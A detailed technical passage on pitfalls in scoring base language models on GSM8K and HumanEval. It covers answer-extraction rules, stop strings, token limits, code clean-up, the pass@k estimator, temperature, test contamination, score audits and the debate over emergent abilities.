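The losses can be large even when each fault is fairly uncommon. Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems, uses the marker in 70% of its correct solutions and stops cleanly after 80% of them, and the two faults are independent. Ignoring f, strict match gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, and flexible extract gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. Both scores are well below 40%, so their rough agreement is not evidence that either is close to the true solve rate.

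### Where the output stops

Erkan's *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* includes an output in which a base model correctly answers 16 to a GSM8K problem about seashells, then writes "Question:", repeats the problem and answers 8. The harness's stop string would have ended this output after the first answer. *INTACT* (2026), a study of training models to reason without writing out the steps, gets the same result by discarding everything after a newly generated "Question:". Cutting the text after generation wastes some computing time, but it lets the evaluator change the cutoff rule without running the model again.

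The stop string has to match the label in the prompt, or it will rarely stop the output. A quoting mistake can have the same effect. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that `'\n'`, written in single quotes in the settings file, means a backslash followed by the letter n, not a line break. The model will almost never write those two characters, so the stop string will almost never end generation.

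Stop strings that cut off an answer too early do more obvious damage. An older version of the harness stopped GSM8K outputs at any colon, and Hugging Face used that version for its Open LLM Leaderboard. In 2024, ArkaAbacus pointed out in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight* that Llama 3 models often write colons in the middle of a solution. Removing the colon from the list raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score from 85.8% to 90.9%, and that of a further-trained version called Smaug from 67.8% to 88.9%. The leaderboard team replied that they had frozen the settings so that all models were tested the same way, which should keep the overall ranking fair. But the colon rule affected these two models unequally, widening the gap between them from 2 points to 18.

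*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an even larger error on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. The test's published settings stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break at the start of its reasoning, so every output was empty and the model scored 0.0%. Without that stop string, it scored 85.9%.

Stopping early can also give false credit. Suppose the correct answer is 18 rolls, and a model finds it but then adds "Now share them among the trays: 18 / 6 = 3" and answers 3. A stop at the colon leaves 18 as the last number, so flexible extract marks the wrong answer as correct. Requiring a line break before the label, such as stopping only when a new line starts with "Question:", makes these errors much rarer.

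### The token limit

If the model doesn't stop on its own and no stop string appears, the token limit ends the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) varied only this limit for Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, on the full GSM8K test set.

| Limit (new tokens) | GSM8K score | Outputs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
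| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

A 256-token limit, which *Beyond Data Schedule* used for its GSM8K scores, lowers this model's score by over 40 points. The drop would probably be much smaller for a base model given few-shot examples instead of a zero-shot prompt, because the model copies the length of the examples, and GSM8K's reference solutions are short.

An output that reaches the token limit can still be marked correct. With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of the outputs finished, but the score was 51.6%. Even if every finished output was right, about a tenth of all problems must have been marked correct from an output that was cut off. Some of those outputs probably already contained the answer, and in others an intermediate number may have matched it by chance.

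Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no outputs reach it. That works for a model that stops when it is done, but a base model may solve the problem in 100 tokens and then invent new questions until it reaches the limit, however high. *INTACT* raised the limit from 512 to 768 tokens because the lower one had cut off up to 13.9% of the outputs on some mathematics problems. Most scores changed by a few tenths of a point, and Qwen2.5-3B gained 1.3 points, but Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy because it rarely stops. For a base model, it is more useful to measure how many outputs reach the limit before giving any answer, as a share of the total, after the evaluator has cut off invented questions.

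### When the filter finds no answer

Most evaluators count an output with no readable answer as wrong. *Beyond the Opening* (2026), for instance, treats unfinished reasoning and missing answers as incorrect. This convention is defensible because it prevents evaluators from dropping hard problems by calling their outputs unreadable. But it also makes the score depend partly on how well the model has learned to present an answer, and a model early in training may not have learned that yet.

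*Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores on multiple-choice tests may fall below random guessing early in training. An evaluator who sees a below-chance score can tell that something is wrong. On GSM8K, random guessing scores near zero, so evaluators can't use this check.

The convention can also exaggerate the effect of a training method. Wang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one on ordinary text and the other on text with explanations added by another model. The first scored 19.2% on GSM8K and the second 50.1%. Some of that gap could exist because the second model learned to end its solutions with a clear answer. But most of it is probably real, because the models scored 33.8% and 82.4% on MATH-500 after the same fine-tuning, which should have taught them both the same answer format.

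Reporting the share of unreadable outputs, m, alongside the score, s, gives readers a range, from s if every unreadable output was wrong to s + m if every one was right. Dropping the unreadable outputs and reporting s/(1 − m) assumes that they are correct as often as the rest.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) tested eight small instruction-tuned models on a corrected version of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the models reasoned before answering, regular expressions found no answer in 8.2% of the outputs, and the average score was 57.6%. Dropping those outputs would give 62.7%, the score to expect if they were right as often as the rest. A model trained to extract answers gave 60.3%, about halfway between. This suggests that the unreadable outputs were right less often than the others, though the model may also have read some of the others differently.

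The missing-answer rate is useful only for an extraction rule that can fail to find an answer. Flexible extract accepts any number, and nearly every attempt at a GSM8K problem contains one, so its missing-answer rate will be close to zero even when it extracts the wrong number half the time.

### How far strict match and flexible extract disagree

Verma also generated one set of Qwen3-8B outputs and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, requiring the hash signs gave 87.9%, and a looser pattern that looked for answer phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%. A rule that sounds more permissive can score far lower, perhaps because many equals signs in a solution are followed by intermediate results.

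The difference is much larger for models that seldom write the marker. *zip2zip++* (2026) reports that Phi-3.5-mini scored 37% with strict match and 75% with flexible extraction. Another model in the same study scored 66% with strict match but 49% with the last number, because the last-number rule failed on 275 of its 1,319 outputs. The difference was smaller for reasoning models trained to put the answer in a special tag. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that requiring the tag lowered most of their scores by 1 or 2 points, but lowered one model's score by 9.2. Without the requirement, that model was level with the best.

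When two models' outputs have different faults, the choice of filter can determine which model scores higher. *vSkipper* (2026) compares a model with a modified version that skips some of its layers to save time. Strict match finds no usable answer in 20.5% of the original model's outputs, partly because of dollar signs after the marker. The modified version sometimes adds a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and flexible extract takes 95 as the answer. The modified version scores 5.5 points lower than the original with flexible extract but 5.3 points higher with strict match.

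None of these figures is a reliable estimate for base models. Few-shot examples teach a base model to write the hash signs fairly reliably, so strict match probably misses fewer correct answers than it does with a chat model that has its own answer format. Base models more often keep writing after the answer, so flexible extract is riskier than strict match unless the evaluator cuts off the extra text first.

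### Trying several patterns in order

Strict match and flexible extract mostly fail on different outputs, so the obvious remedy is to combine them. *vSkipper* uses the strict answer if there is one and the flexible answer otherwise, and applies this rule to every model it compares. *zip2zip++* does nearly the same. In the earlier example of a model that solves 40% of the problems, the combined rule loses only the 6% of correct solutions (0.3 × 0.2) that lack the marker and also run on. The score rises to 0.4 × 0.94 = 37.6%.

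A combined rule can still extract the wrong answer if the output continues past the first solution. Suppose the model solves the baker's problem without the marker, then invents a question about melons and ends that solution with "#### 96". The rule takes 96 because it is marked, although flexible extract on the first solution alone would have found 18. The evaluator should therefore cut the output at the new question before looking for an answer. *INTACT* makes this cut, then looks in turn for a number after hash signs, a number after the phrase "answer is", a boxed value and the last number, and uses the first it finds. It accepts answers within 0.0001 of the reference, so "18.00" matches 18.

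The boxed value is there because many models now write their final answer as `\boxed{18}`, a convention from mathematical typesetting. The GSM8K prompt in EvalScope, another evaluation program, includes an instruction to box the answer. Flexible extract can read a boxed answer as long as no number follows it, but strict match gives it no credit. A rule that accepts only boxed answers would be a poor choice for base models because, as Lyu found, they mostly don't box their answers even when the prompt requests it.

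Some rules search only the end of the output. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) takes the first number in the last box or, if there is no box, the last number in the final 160 characters. The training library XTuner searches the final 300 characters. This is sensible for a model that stops after its answer, but if a base model keeps generating text, the final 160 characters may well belong to a different problem.

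Each added pattern makes the grader more likely to extract a number that isn't the model's final answer. A search for "answer is" will find 20 in "a common wrong answer is 20". The risk is much greater if the grader accepts a solution whenever any part of it matches the reference. With plain substring matching, a reference answer of 8 also matches 18, 80 and 108. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) reports both a strict GSM8K score and a loose one that needs only a substring match. It uses the loose score because Gemma 3 models did badly on the strict one.

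Evaluators should fix the answer-extraction patterns and their order before looking at any test scores. They can develop the patterns on the same training problems they use to choose a prompt, and reading about 50 of those outputs should reveal most of a model's habits.

### Symbolic checkers and extraction by another model

Pattern matching can find an answer, but it can't determine whether two ways of writing it are equivalent. Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, parses the model's answer and the reference as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal. The benefit is modest for GSM8K, because the answers are whole numbers and a numerical comparison already handles "18.00". It matters more on MATH, where 1/2 and 0.5 should both count. Extraction is also harder on MATH. In *Hendrycks Math extraction rule seems too strict* (2024), fzyzcjy reported that the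 harness's MATH rule took the text between dollar signs, so it missed a boxed 42 that the model had set off with brackets.

A symbolic checker can give credit for an unfinished answer. A model that writes `\boxed{90 - 72}` has set up the baker's problem correctly but not done the subtraction, and a checker that evaluates the expression will mark it right. The checker also can't fix a wrong extraction. If the extraction rule has picked 12 from an invented question about melons, the checker will compare 12 with 18 and mark the response wrong.

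A language model can do the extraction instead. Molfese and colleagues tested xFinder, a pair of small models that other researchers had trained to extract the chosen option from an answer. Human annotators read 1,000 outputs and recorded the option chosen in each. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, regular expressions scored 92.5 against the annotators, and the two xFinder models scored about 95. The annotators scored 98.5 against each other. When the outputs contained step-by-step reasoning, the scores fell to 84.3 for regular expressions and about 90 for xFinder. The questions were multiple-choice, so these figures don't carry over directly to GSM8K, but GSM8K outputs also usually contain long reasoning.

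The more worrying errors were on outputs that had no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues made 1,000 outputs in which the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another. The larger xFinder model (8 billion parameters) flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. In another test, they gave it ambiguous answers that chose no option. With one wording, it still named an option 58.9% of the time, and 68.2% of those options were correct. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time, so the extractor was evidently solving some of the questions itself. About 40% of these outputs (58.9% × 68.2%) would have earned credit for an answer the tested model never gave. The wording was designed to provoke this error, so 40% is not a typical rate, but a weak base model produces many muddled outputs of this sort.

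The same error can occur on GSM8K. A capable extractor that sees the baker's question and an output that breaks off at "90 - 72 =" can easily supply the 18 itself. An evaluator can make this less likely by hiding the question from the extractor and asking it to copy the answer exactly. A program should then check that the copied text is in the output. The unfinished solution doesn't contain 18, so this check would catch the error.

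Some evaluators have a model grade the whole response. Erkan's team used Qwen3-32B to judge whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text, regardless of format. This method rightly credits the seashell solution, which reached 16 before the model answered the repeated question with 8. But it would also credit a solution that correctly finds 18 rolls, then divides them among the 6 trays and concludes that 3 remain. By default, NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)* benchmarks use a pattern to extract the last boxed answer, and the judge model only compares that answer with the reference. This gives the judge less opportunity to solve the problem itself, but its accuracy on a base model's response still depends on the pattern extracting the right text.

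## Running HumanEval: completing the code and testing it

HumanEval avoids most of the trouble with answer extraction because the grader runs the code instead of searching the text for an answer. Each prompt is the start of a Python file, and a solution is the next few lines, so a base model needs no instruction and usually no solved example.

The evaluator gives the model the function stub and lets it write until a stop string appears. A script then joins the prompt, the completion and the problem's unit tests into one file and runs it with a time limit. Model-written code can delete files or open network connections, so the file should run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine. OpenAI's original scoring code, *human-eval*, comes with the line that runs the programs commented out so that users read a warning first.

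HumanEval's format is natural for a base model, so a score near zero is more likely to reflect a lack of ability than it is on GSM8K. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports 0% for GPT-3 and 11.4% for GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. About 8% of GPT-J's training text was code from GitHub, which probably explains the difference. But a fault in the evaluation pipeline can also produce a score of zero.

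### A correct solution that fails

Take the `count_longer` stub from earlier, and suppose the model completes it with the right line, indented by four spaces. The evaluation script then trims the white space from both ends of the completion, which would be harmless on GSM8K. The resulting program is:

```
def count_longer(words, n):
    """Return how many strings in words have more
    than n characters.
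    >>> count_longer(["fig", "banana", "kiwi"], 3)
    2
    """
return sum(len(w) > n for w in words)
```

Python rejects it with the error "'return' outside function", and the problem counts as unsolved. A script that does this to every completion will report a score near 0% for almost any model. The repair is to trim only the end of the completion, so that the last line keeps its indentation:

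```
    return sum(len(w) > n for w in words)
```

Losing a single space has the same effect. Some tokenizers drop one leading space when they convert the completion back to text without the prompt. The first line of the solution is then indented three spaces while the description above it is indented four, and Python rejects the program with an indentation error. Converting the prompt and completion together, then cutting off the prompt, avoids this.

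### Stop strings and clean-up

Chen and colleagues used five stop strings, each a line break followed directly by `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. A function's body is indented, so any of these at the left margin normally means the function has ended.

The list doesn't cover everything a base model may write after the function. If the model adds an unindented sentence such as "This function counts the long words", none of the five strings stops it. The sentence is a syntax error, so the whole program fails even if the function is correct.

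A stop string can also end a completion too early. If a solution calls a helper function that the model defines further down, the stop string cuts the helper off. The completion can even be empty if the model starts by repeating the function header, such as `def count_longer(words, n):`. If the evaluator has removed the prompt's final line break, the model writes a line break and then `def`, which triggers the stop string immediately. The function then contains only its description, which is valid Python, so the program runs, returns nothing and fails the tests without a syntax error. If the prompt keeps its line break, the completion starts with `def` alone, the stop string doesn't match, and the second definition replaces the first. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) handles repeated headers by deleting any prompt text that the model has copied.

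Imports cause a similar problem. Some HumanEval prompts begin with `from typing import List`, and a clean-up program that keeps only the model's function loses that line. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) therefore puts the prompt back before cleaning up the code. It is less clear what to do when a model calls `math.sqrt` without importing `math`. Strictly, the program is wrong, but a base model completing a function can't go back to the top of the file. Adding the common imports is reasonable if the evaluator does it for every model. A program can also fail because the test machine lacks a package, which isn't an error in the model's code. A user in OpenAI's *Issues* reports a failure because `scipy` was missing.

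Stray characters can break correct code too. In 2022, Muennighoff's *Correct HumanEval scores* replaced the BLOOM model's published scores because the earlier evaluation had left end-of-text markers in the code. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes several models whose otherwise correct programs contained Unicode characters that Python couldn't read.

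Markdown fences, the lines of three backticks around code in a chat reply, are mostly a problem for tuned models. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), two fine-tuned models had learned from their training data to write fences, while the base model never wrote one. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) reports that fences in some of Dream 7B's outputs lowered its HumanEval score by around 8%. Extracting the code brought it within 2% of the published score.

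Clean-up programs have bugs, so evaluators should keep the raw outputs. EvalPlus, a set of evaluation tools and stricter tests, includes a program that checks the syntax of each solution before and after clean-up. If valid code becomes invalid, the clean-up caused the error.

### Where the prompt ends

Punctuation in code can cause the same kind of problem as the trailing space described earlier, because tokenizers also merge punctuation marks. In `def main():`, the characters `():` are often a single token. If a prompt ends after `()`, the model has to write the colon as a separate token, a sequence that almost never appeared in its training data.

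Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured the effect by giving models the trivial task of repeating a piece of code. The prompt included the start of the copy and ended partway through such a token. Llama-3.1-8B continued correctly 5.2% of the time, compared with 99.2% when the prompt ended just before the token. The other four models showed similar drops on code, and larger models did no better than small ones. The researchers chose the break points to cause the problem, so accuracy won't drop nearly as much on a typical HumanEval prompt.

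HumanEval prompts usually end with three quotation marks and a line break. Whether to keep the line break depends on the tokenizer. Some tokenizers merge it with the indentation that follows, so ending the prompt with a line break splits a token. Others, including Llama 3's, can merge it with the quotation marks before it, and then removing it splits a token. BigCode's *Big Code Models Leaderboard* removes the line break for base models. To check a particular model, an evaluator can tokenize a prompt and its reference solution as one text and see whether any token spans the boundary between them.

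If a prompt ends partway through a token, "token healing" removes the prompt's last token and lets the model choose a replacement that starts with the same characters. For Qwen3-32B, this raised accuracy on a code-copying task from 5% to 94%. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes an exact method that considers all valid token sequences that could contain the prompt, and it reached 100% on the same task.

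### How the main tools differ

| Tool | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Output and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original code | User writes the generation step | The same | Expects the completion without the prompt; example code draws 200 samples |
| BigCode harness | Original stub, last line break removed | Separate instruction prompt | 50 samples at temperature 0.2 on the leaderboard |
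| lm-evaluation-harness | `humaneval` task | `humaneval_instruct` task | Instruct task starts the answer for the model and looks for a code block |
| EvalPlus | Completion prompt | Chat prompt | Cleans up code; leaderboard uses one greedy answer |

It is easy to run the wrong variant on a base model. EvalPlus uses a chat prompt if the tokenizer has a chat template. Some base models come with one, so they get the chat prompt unless the user sets `--force-base-prompt`. NVIDIA's *BigCode Evaluation Type* lists the original HumanEval task as working only with a completions endpoint, which continues raw text, and the instruction variant as working only with a chat endpoint.

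The version of lm-evaluation-harness also matters. Its *HumanEval* changelog records three rounds of fixes to the instruction variant in 2025. In March the developers corrected a typo in the text that starts the answer. In June they corrected the prompt format and a bug in how the tool finds the code block, and in August they fixed a trailing space in the starting text.

The next table compares reported scores with re-runs. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collected the reported scores for the Code Llama models, and BigCode did the re-runs. For the other three models, *dQwen3.5* (2026) gives both the published score and its own re-run of the same base checkpoint.

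| Base model | Reported | Re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 33.5 | 30.0 | −3.5 |
| Code Llama 13B | 36.0 | 35.1 | −0.9 |
| Code Llama Python 7B | 38.4 | 40.5 | +2.1 |
| LLaDA 8B | 35.4 | 33.5 | −1.9 |
| CoDA | 29.3 | 25.0 | −4.3 |
| Dream 7B | 57.9 | 44.5 | −13.4 |

Most of the differences are a few points. With 50 samples for each of 164 problems, random sampling adds a standard error of at most about 0.6 points to BigCode's scores. A reported score based on one greedy answer per problem could easily be off by more, so the Code Llama gaps need not mean that either pipeline was faulty. Dream's 13-point gap is harder to explain by chance. *dQwen3.5* attributes it to different generation or post-processing choices in the developers' own script.

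The program that runs the tests can also lower a score. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) scored the same outputs from the Qwen2.5-7B base model with two such programs. The older one couldn't process the tests for eleven HumanEval problems and gave them all zero. At the largest number of samples, the newer one raised the combined score on 421 HumanEval and MBPP problems from 41.57% to 44.18%. That increase equals eleven problems, so the model had apparently solved all eleven that the older program couldn't test. Those problems are worth 6.7 points on HumanEval alone.

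Two quick tests would catch many of these faults. The first is to run the scorer on the reference solutions, which should all pass, and on some deliberately broken programs, which should all fail. The second, which also tests the generation step, is to run a small model with a known score. *Programming Capabilities*, a Northeastern University course assignment, has students reproduce a score of 12% for SmolLM2-360M, which fits on a laptop.

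### Deriving pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions to a problem passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n samples, where n is larger than k, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that k samples picked at random from the n would include at least one correct one. Drawing only k samples and checking whether any passes would give just a yes or a no for each problem.

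Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(n,k) possible picks, and C(n−c,k) of them contain only failures. The chance of picking only failures is the ratio of the two, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k)

If there are fewer than k failures, every pick of k samples contains a success and the estimate is 1. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true probability. This is because k samples picked at random from n independent ones are statistically the same as k fresh samples.

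Suppose 2 of 20 samples are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 18/20 = 10%. For pass@10, a random pick of ten fails only if both correct samples are among the ten left out. The chance of that is 10/20 × 9/19 = 23.7%, so pass@10 is 76.3%.

Using 1 − (1 − c/n)^k instead of the estimator gives results that are too low on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.9^10 = 65%. Putting the benchmark's average score into the same formula usually gives a result that is too high. Code Llama 7B has a pass@1 of 33.5%, which would imply a pass@10 of 98%, but its reported pass@10 is 59.6%. The model solves some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever, and extra attempts change little for either group. The evaluator therefore has to apply the estimator to each problem separately and then average the results.

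The formula needs at least k samples, so OpenAI's script skips pass@10 when there are only five. For pass@1 the estimate is c/n, and a larger n makes it less noisy. Published scores use different values of n. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder used 200 samples per problem for open models but 20 for models behind an API.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most likely one. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.2 these become about 97%, 3% and 0.01%, and at 0.8 about 65%, 28% and 7%. Greedy decoding, or temperature 0, always picks the most likely token.

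If only the first token leads to a correct program, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers pass@1 from 97% to 65%. If only the second token does, ten samples include it about a quarter of the time at 0.2 and 96% of the time at 0.8. Low temperatures therefore tend to suit pass@1, while higher ones tend to suit pass@k with a large k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

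For GPT-Neo, the same researchers reported the best result from three temperatures. Choosing the best result inflates the score slightly, just as keeping the best of several prompts does, so it is better to choose the temperature using other problems.

### Why a score can be too high

HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. EvalPlus built HumanEval+ from the same problems with about 80 times as many tests. In the *dQwen3.5* re-runs, the Dream-Coder 7B base model passes 108 problems on HumanEval and 95 on HumanEval+, while CoDA passes 41 and 33. About an eighth of Dream-Coder's passing solutions and a fifth of CoDA's therefore failed the extra tests.

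Even the official solutions contain errors. The *EvalPlus Poster* (2023) counts 18 faulty ones, or 11% of the problems. One is supposed to check whether a date is valid, and includes this condition:

```
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. A model that makes the same mistake can still get credit if the original tests don't include such a date.

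Faulty tests can also lower a score. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/human-eval issues and pull requests* lists a complaint that the tests for task 67 are impossible to satisfy. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* reports that the HumanEval+ tests for problem 139 sometimes timed out, so the same program could pass on one run and fail on the next. Each problem accounts for only 0.6 points of the score.

Leaked solutions could matter much more, especially for base models, whose training data includes large amounts of public code. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and its problems and answers have been widely copied online. Solutions can also enter the training data through synthetic examples written by another model. Lambert notes that the Tülu 3 team found HumanEval problems in Evol-CodeAlpaca, a popular training set. HumanEval+ doesn't solve this, because a memorized correct solution passes the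 extra tests too.

### Newer code tests

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2025) argues that HumanEval and MBPP are no longer sufficient, partly because of this contamination. The benchmark keeps adding contest problems and records their release dates, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data ends. NVIDIA and the developers of ERNIE 5.0 report LiveCodeBench scores for their base models, while GLM-5-Base has an EvalPlus score.

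DeepSeek uses BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call functions from many Python libraries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives pass@1 scores for three base models on both tests:

| Base model | HumanEval (zero-shot) | BigCodeBench (3-shot) |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 69.5 | 56.8 |
| V4-Pro | 76.8 | 59.2 |
| V4.1-Flash | 79.4 | 60.6 |

The models rank in the same order, but the gap between first and last shrinks from ten points to four. These scores can't show whether leaked solutions explain any of the difference, because the tests also differ in difficulty and in the skills they require.

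The newer tests are less convenient than HumanEval in some ways. A contest problem is a page of prose that calls for a whole program, so the prompt again has to get a base model to start writing code. DeepSeek gives three solved examples for BigCodeBench and none for HumanEval. It also measures bits per byte on internal documents and private code. This needs no prompt format and is much less exposed to leaks, but a model that predicts code well may still fail to write a working program.

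## Checking whether a near-zero or near-chance score is real

A near-zero or near-chance score can come from any of the faults described so far, but some base models really can't solve the problems. A quick way to spot a suspicious score is to compare it with the same model's scores on similar tests, which Ettinger and colleagues publish for about two dozen base models. Besides Granite's zero on HumanEval, Nemotron Nano 9B's MATH score looks suspicious. The model solves 82.3% of GSM8K but only 4.5% of MATH, while Qwen3 8B, with a similar GSM8K score, solves 51.6% of MATH. Gemma 3 27B scores 12.4% on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, when it writes its answers, and 95.8% when it chooses among options. It also scores 92.4% on SQuAD, another reading test with written answers, so it has no general trouble with that format. In both cases, the prompt, stopping rule or grader probably caused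 correct answers to be marked wrong.

### Five checks, cheapest first

1. Read 20 to 50 randomly chosen raw outputs, next to the exact prompts the model received.
2. Count the outputs that contain no answer, run on into a new problem, or reach the token limit before giving an answer.
3. Re-score a larger sample by hand, or use a more lenient extraction rule and test it against hand-scored outputs.
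4. Try a second prompt, usually the plain layout with solved examples.
5. Measure the probability the model gives to correct answers, preferably in comparison with wrong ones.

The first three checks need only the stored outputs. They should come before the second prompt because a faulty grader may give that prompt a score near zero too, and the evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

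Sorting HumanEval failures by error message helps identify their cause. If Python can't parse most of the programs, the clean-up step is a likely cause. If the programs run but return wrong values, the model probably made the mistakes itself. On four-option multiple choice, the evaluator should count how often the model picks each letter. A model that picks B nearly every time will score about 25% whatever it knows, because the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters.

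### An audit of 100 outputs

In a hypothetical audit, a base model is told to put four hash signs before its final number and attempts all 1,319 GSM8K problems. Strict matching marks 53 outputs (4.0%) correct. The evaluator reads those 53 and finds a genuine solution in each. The evaluator then draws 100 outputs at random from the 1,266 marked wrong and scores them by hand, giving credit if the first complete solution ends in the right number, in any format.

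| What the output contains | Outputs | Credited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solution, wrong number | 41 | 0 |
| Right number, no hash signs | 21 | 21 |
| Right number, no hash signs, then a new problem with a marked answer | 6 | 6 |
| Reasoning that reaches the token limit before an answer | 9 | 0 |
| No attempt, such as a list of further questions | 23 | 0 |

Strict match missed a correct solution in 27 of the 100. The outputs marked wrong make up 96% of the total, so the corrected score is

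4.0% + 0.96 × 27% = 29.9%

The 53 credited outputs add no sampling error because the evaluator read them all. The standard error is 0.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73/100), or 4.3 points. The model solved about 30% of the problems, with a 95% margin of two standard errors, or about 9 points. The pipeline credited only 4.0/29.9, or 13%, of the model's correct solutions. This fraction is r in the earlier formula.

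A lenient extraction rule can narrow the margin without reading many more outputs. Suppose the evaluator cuts each output off where the model starts a new problem, then applies strict match, and uses flexible extract if strict match finds no answer. This rule scores all 1,319 outputs at 28.1%. On the 100 hand-scored outputs, it misses two of the 27 correct solutions and wrongly credits one other output, a net undercount of one in 100. The corrected estimate is 28.1% + 0.96 × 1%, or 29.1%.

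The error now comes only from the outputs on which the rule and the reader disagree. With three disagreements in 100, the standard error is about 0.96 × √(0.03/100), or 1.7 points, and the range shrinks to between 26% and 32%. This margin is rough because it is based on only three disagreements. It would also be too narrow if the evaluator had adjusted the rule to fit the same 100 outputs.

The 23 outputs with no attempt and the nine cut-offs suggest that the prompt and the token limit also lowered the score. The evaluator raises the limit and tries both prompts on 300 training problems. Under the lenient rule, the model scores 31% with the instruction and 44% with the plain layout and eight examples. The hand-corrected 30% was a fair score for the original outputs, but it still understated what the model can do.

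The audit could also have confirmed the low score. If none of the 100 outputs had contained a correct solution, the 3/n rule of thumb would put the upper limit on correct solutions at 3% of the outputs marked wrong. The corrected score would then be between 4% and about 7%, which would rule out a large grading error, though a better prompt might still raise the score.

### Why exact match can hide gradual progress

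Even if the audit confirms that the model solves only 4% of the problems whatever the prompt, the model may be closer to solving the rest than that score suggests. If an answer requires 20 tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets all 20 right with probability p²⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
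|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 removes a third of the errors, yet the exact-match score stays close to zero. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 removes only one expected error but triples the exact-match score. A developer who looks only at exact match would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

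The calculation doesn't apply literally to GSM8K, because the grader checks only the final number and the model can word its solution in many ways. But a solution usually has a few steps that must all be right. With five such steps, a model that gets each one right 50% of the time scores about 3%, and one that gets each right 80% of the time scores about 33%.

### The debate over sudden jumps

This arithmetic became well known through a dispute about larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and large ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it.

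In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps. They started from the finding that a model's average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token) falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of a correct token rises smoothly. If all L tokens of an answer must be correct, accuracy is roughly p to the power L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, whereas the expected number of wrong tokens, roughly L(1 − p), falls smoothly. They acknowledged that tokens are not independent, but found that the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

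"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On the same outputs, accuracy jumped with model size, while the number of edits needed to correct each answer fell smoothly. The paper also uses larger test sets, because a test of n problems can't show a success rate much below 1/n, and on these even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics that give either full or no credit on each question: exact match and the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

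Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out that models sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and several later results suggest that some jumps are real. The 2022 paper had already found that on three BIG-Bench tasks, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit for overlapping words. This evidence is fairly weak, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves change sharply when the error per token changes slightly.

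Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared the models' scores with their pretraining loss instead of their size. On GSM8K, MMLU and two Chinese tests, scores stayed near zero or chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. On MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval, the threshold remained even when they measured the probability of the correct option, which changes continuously.

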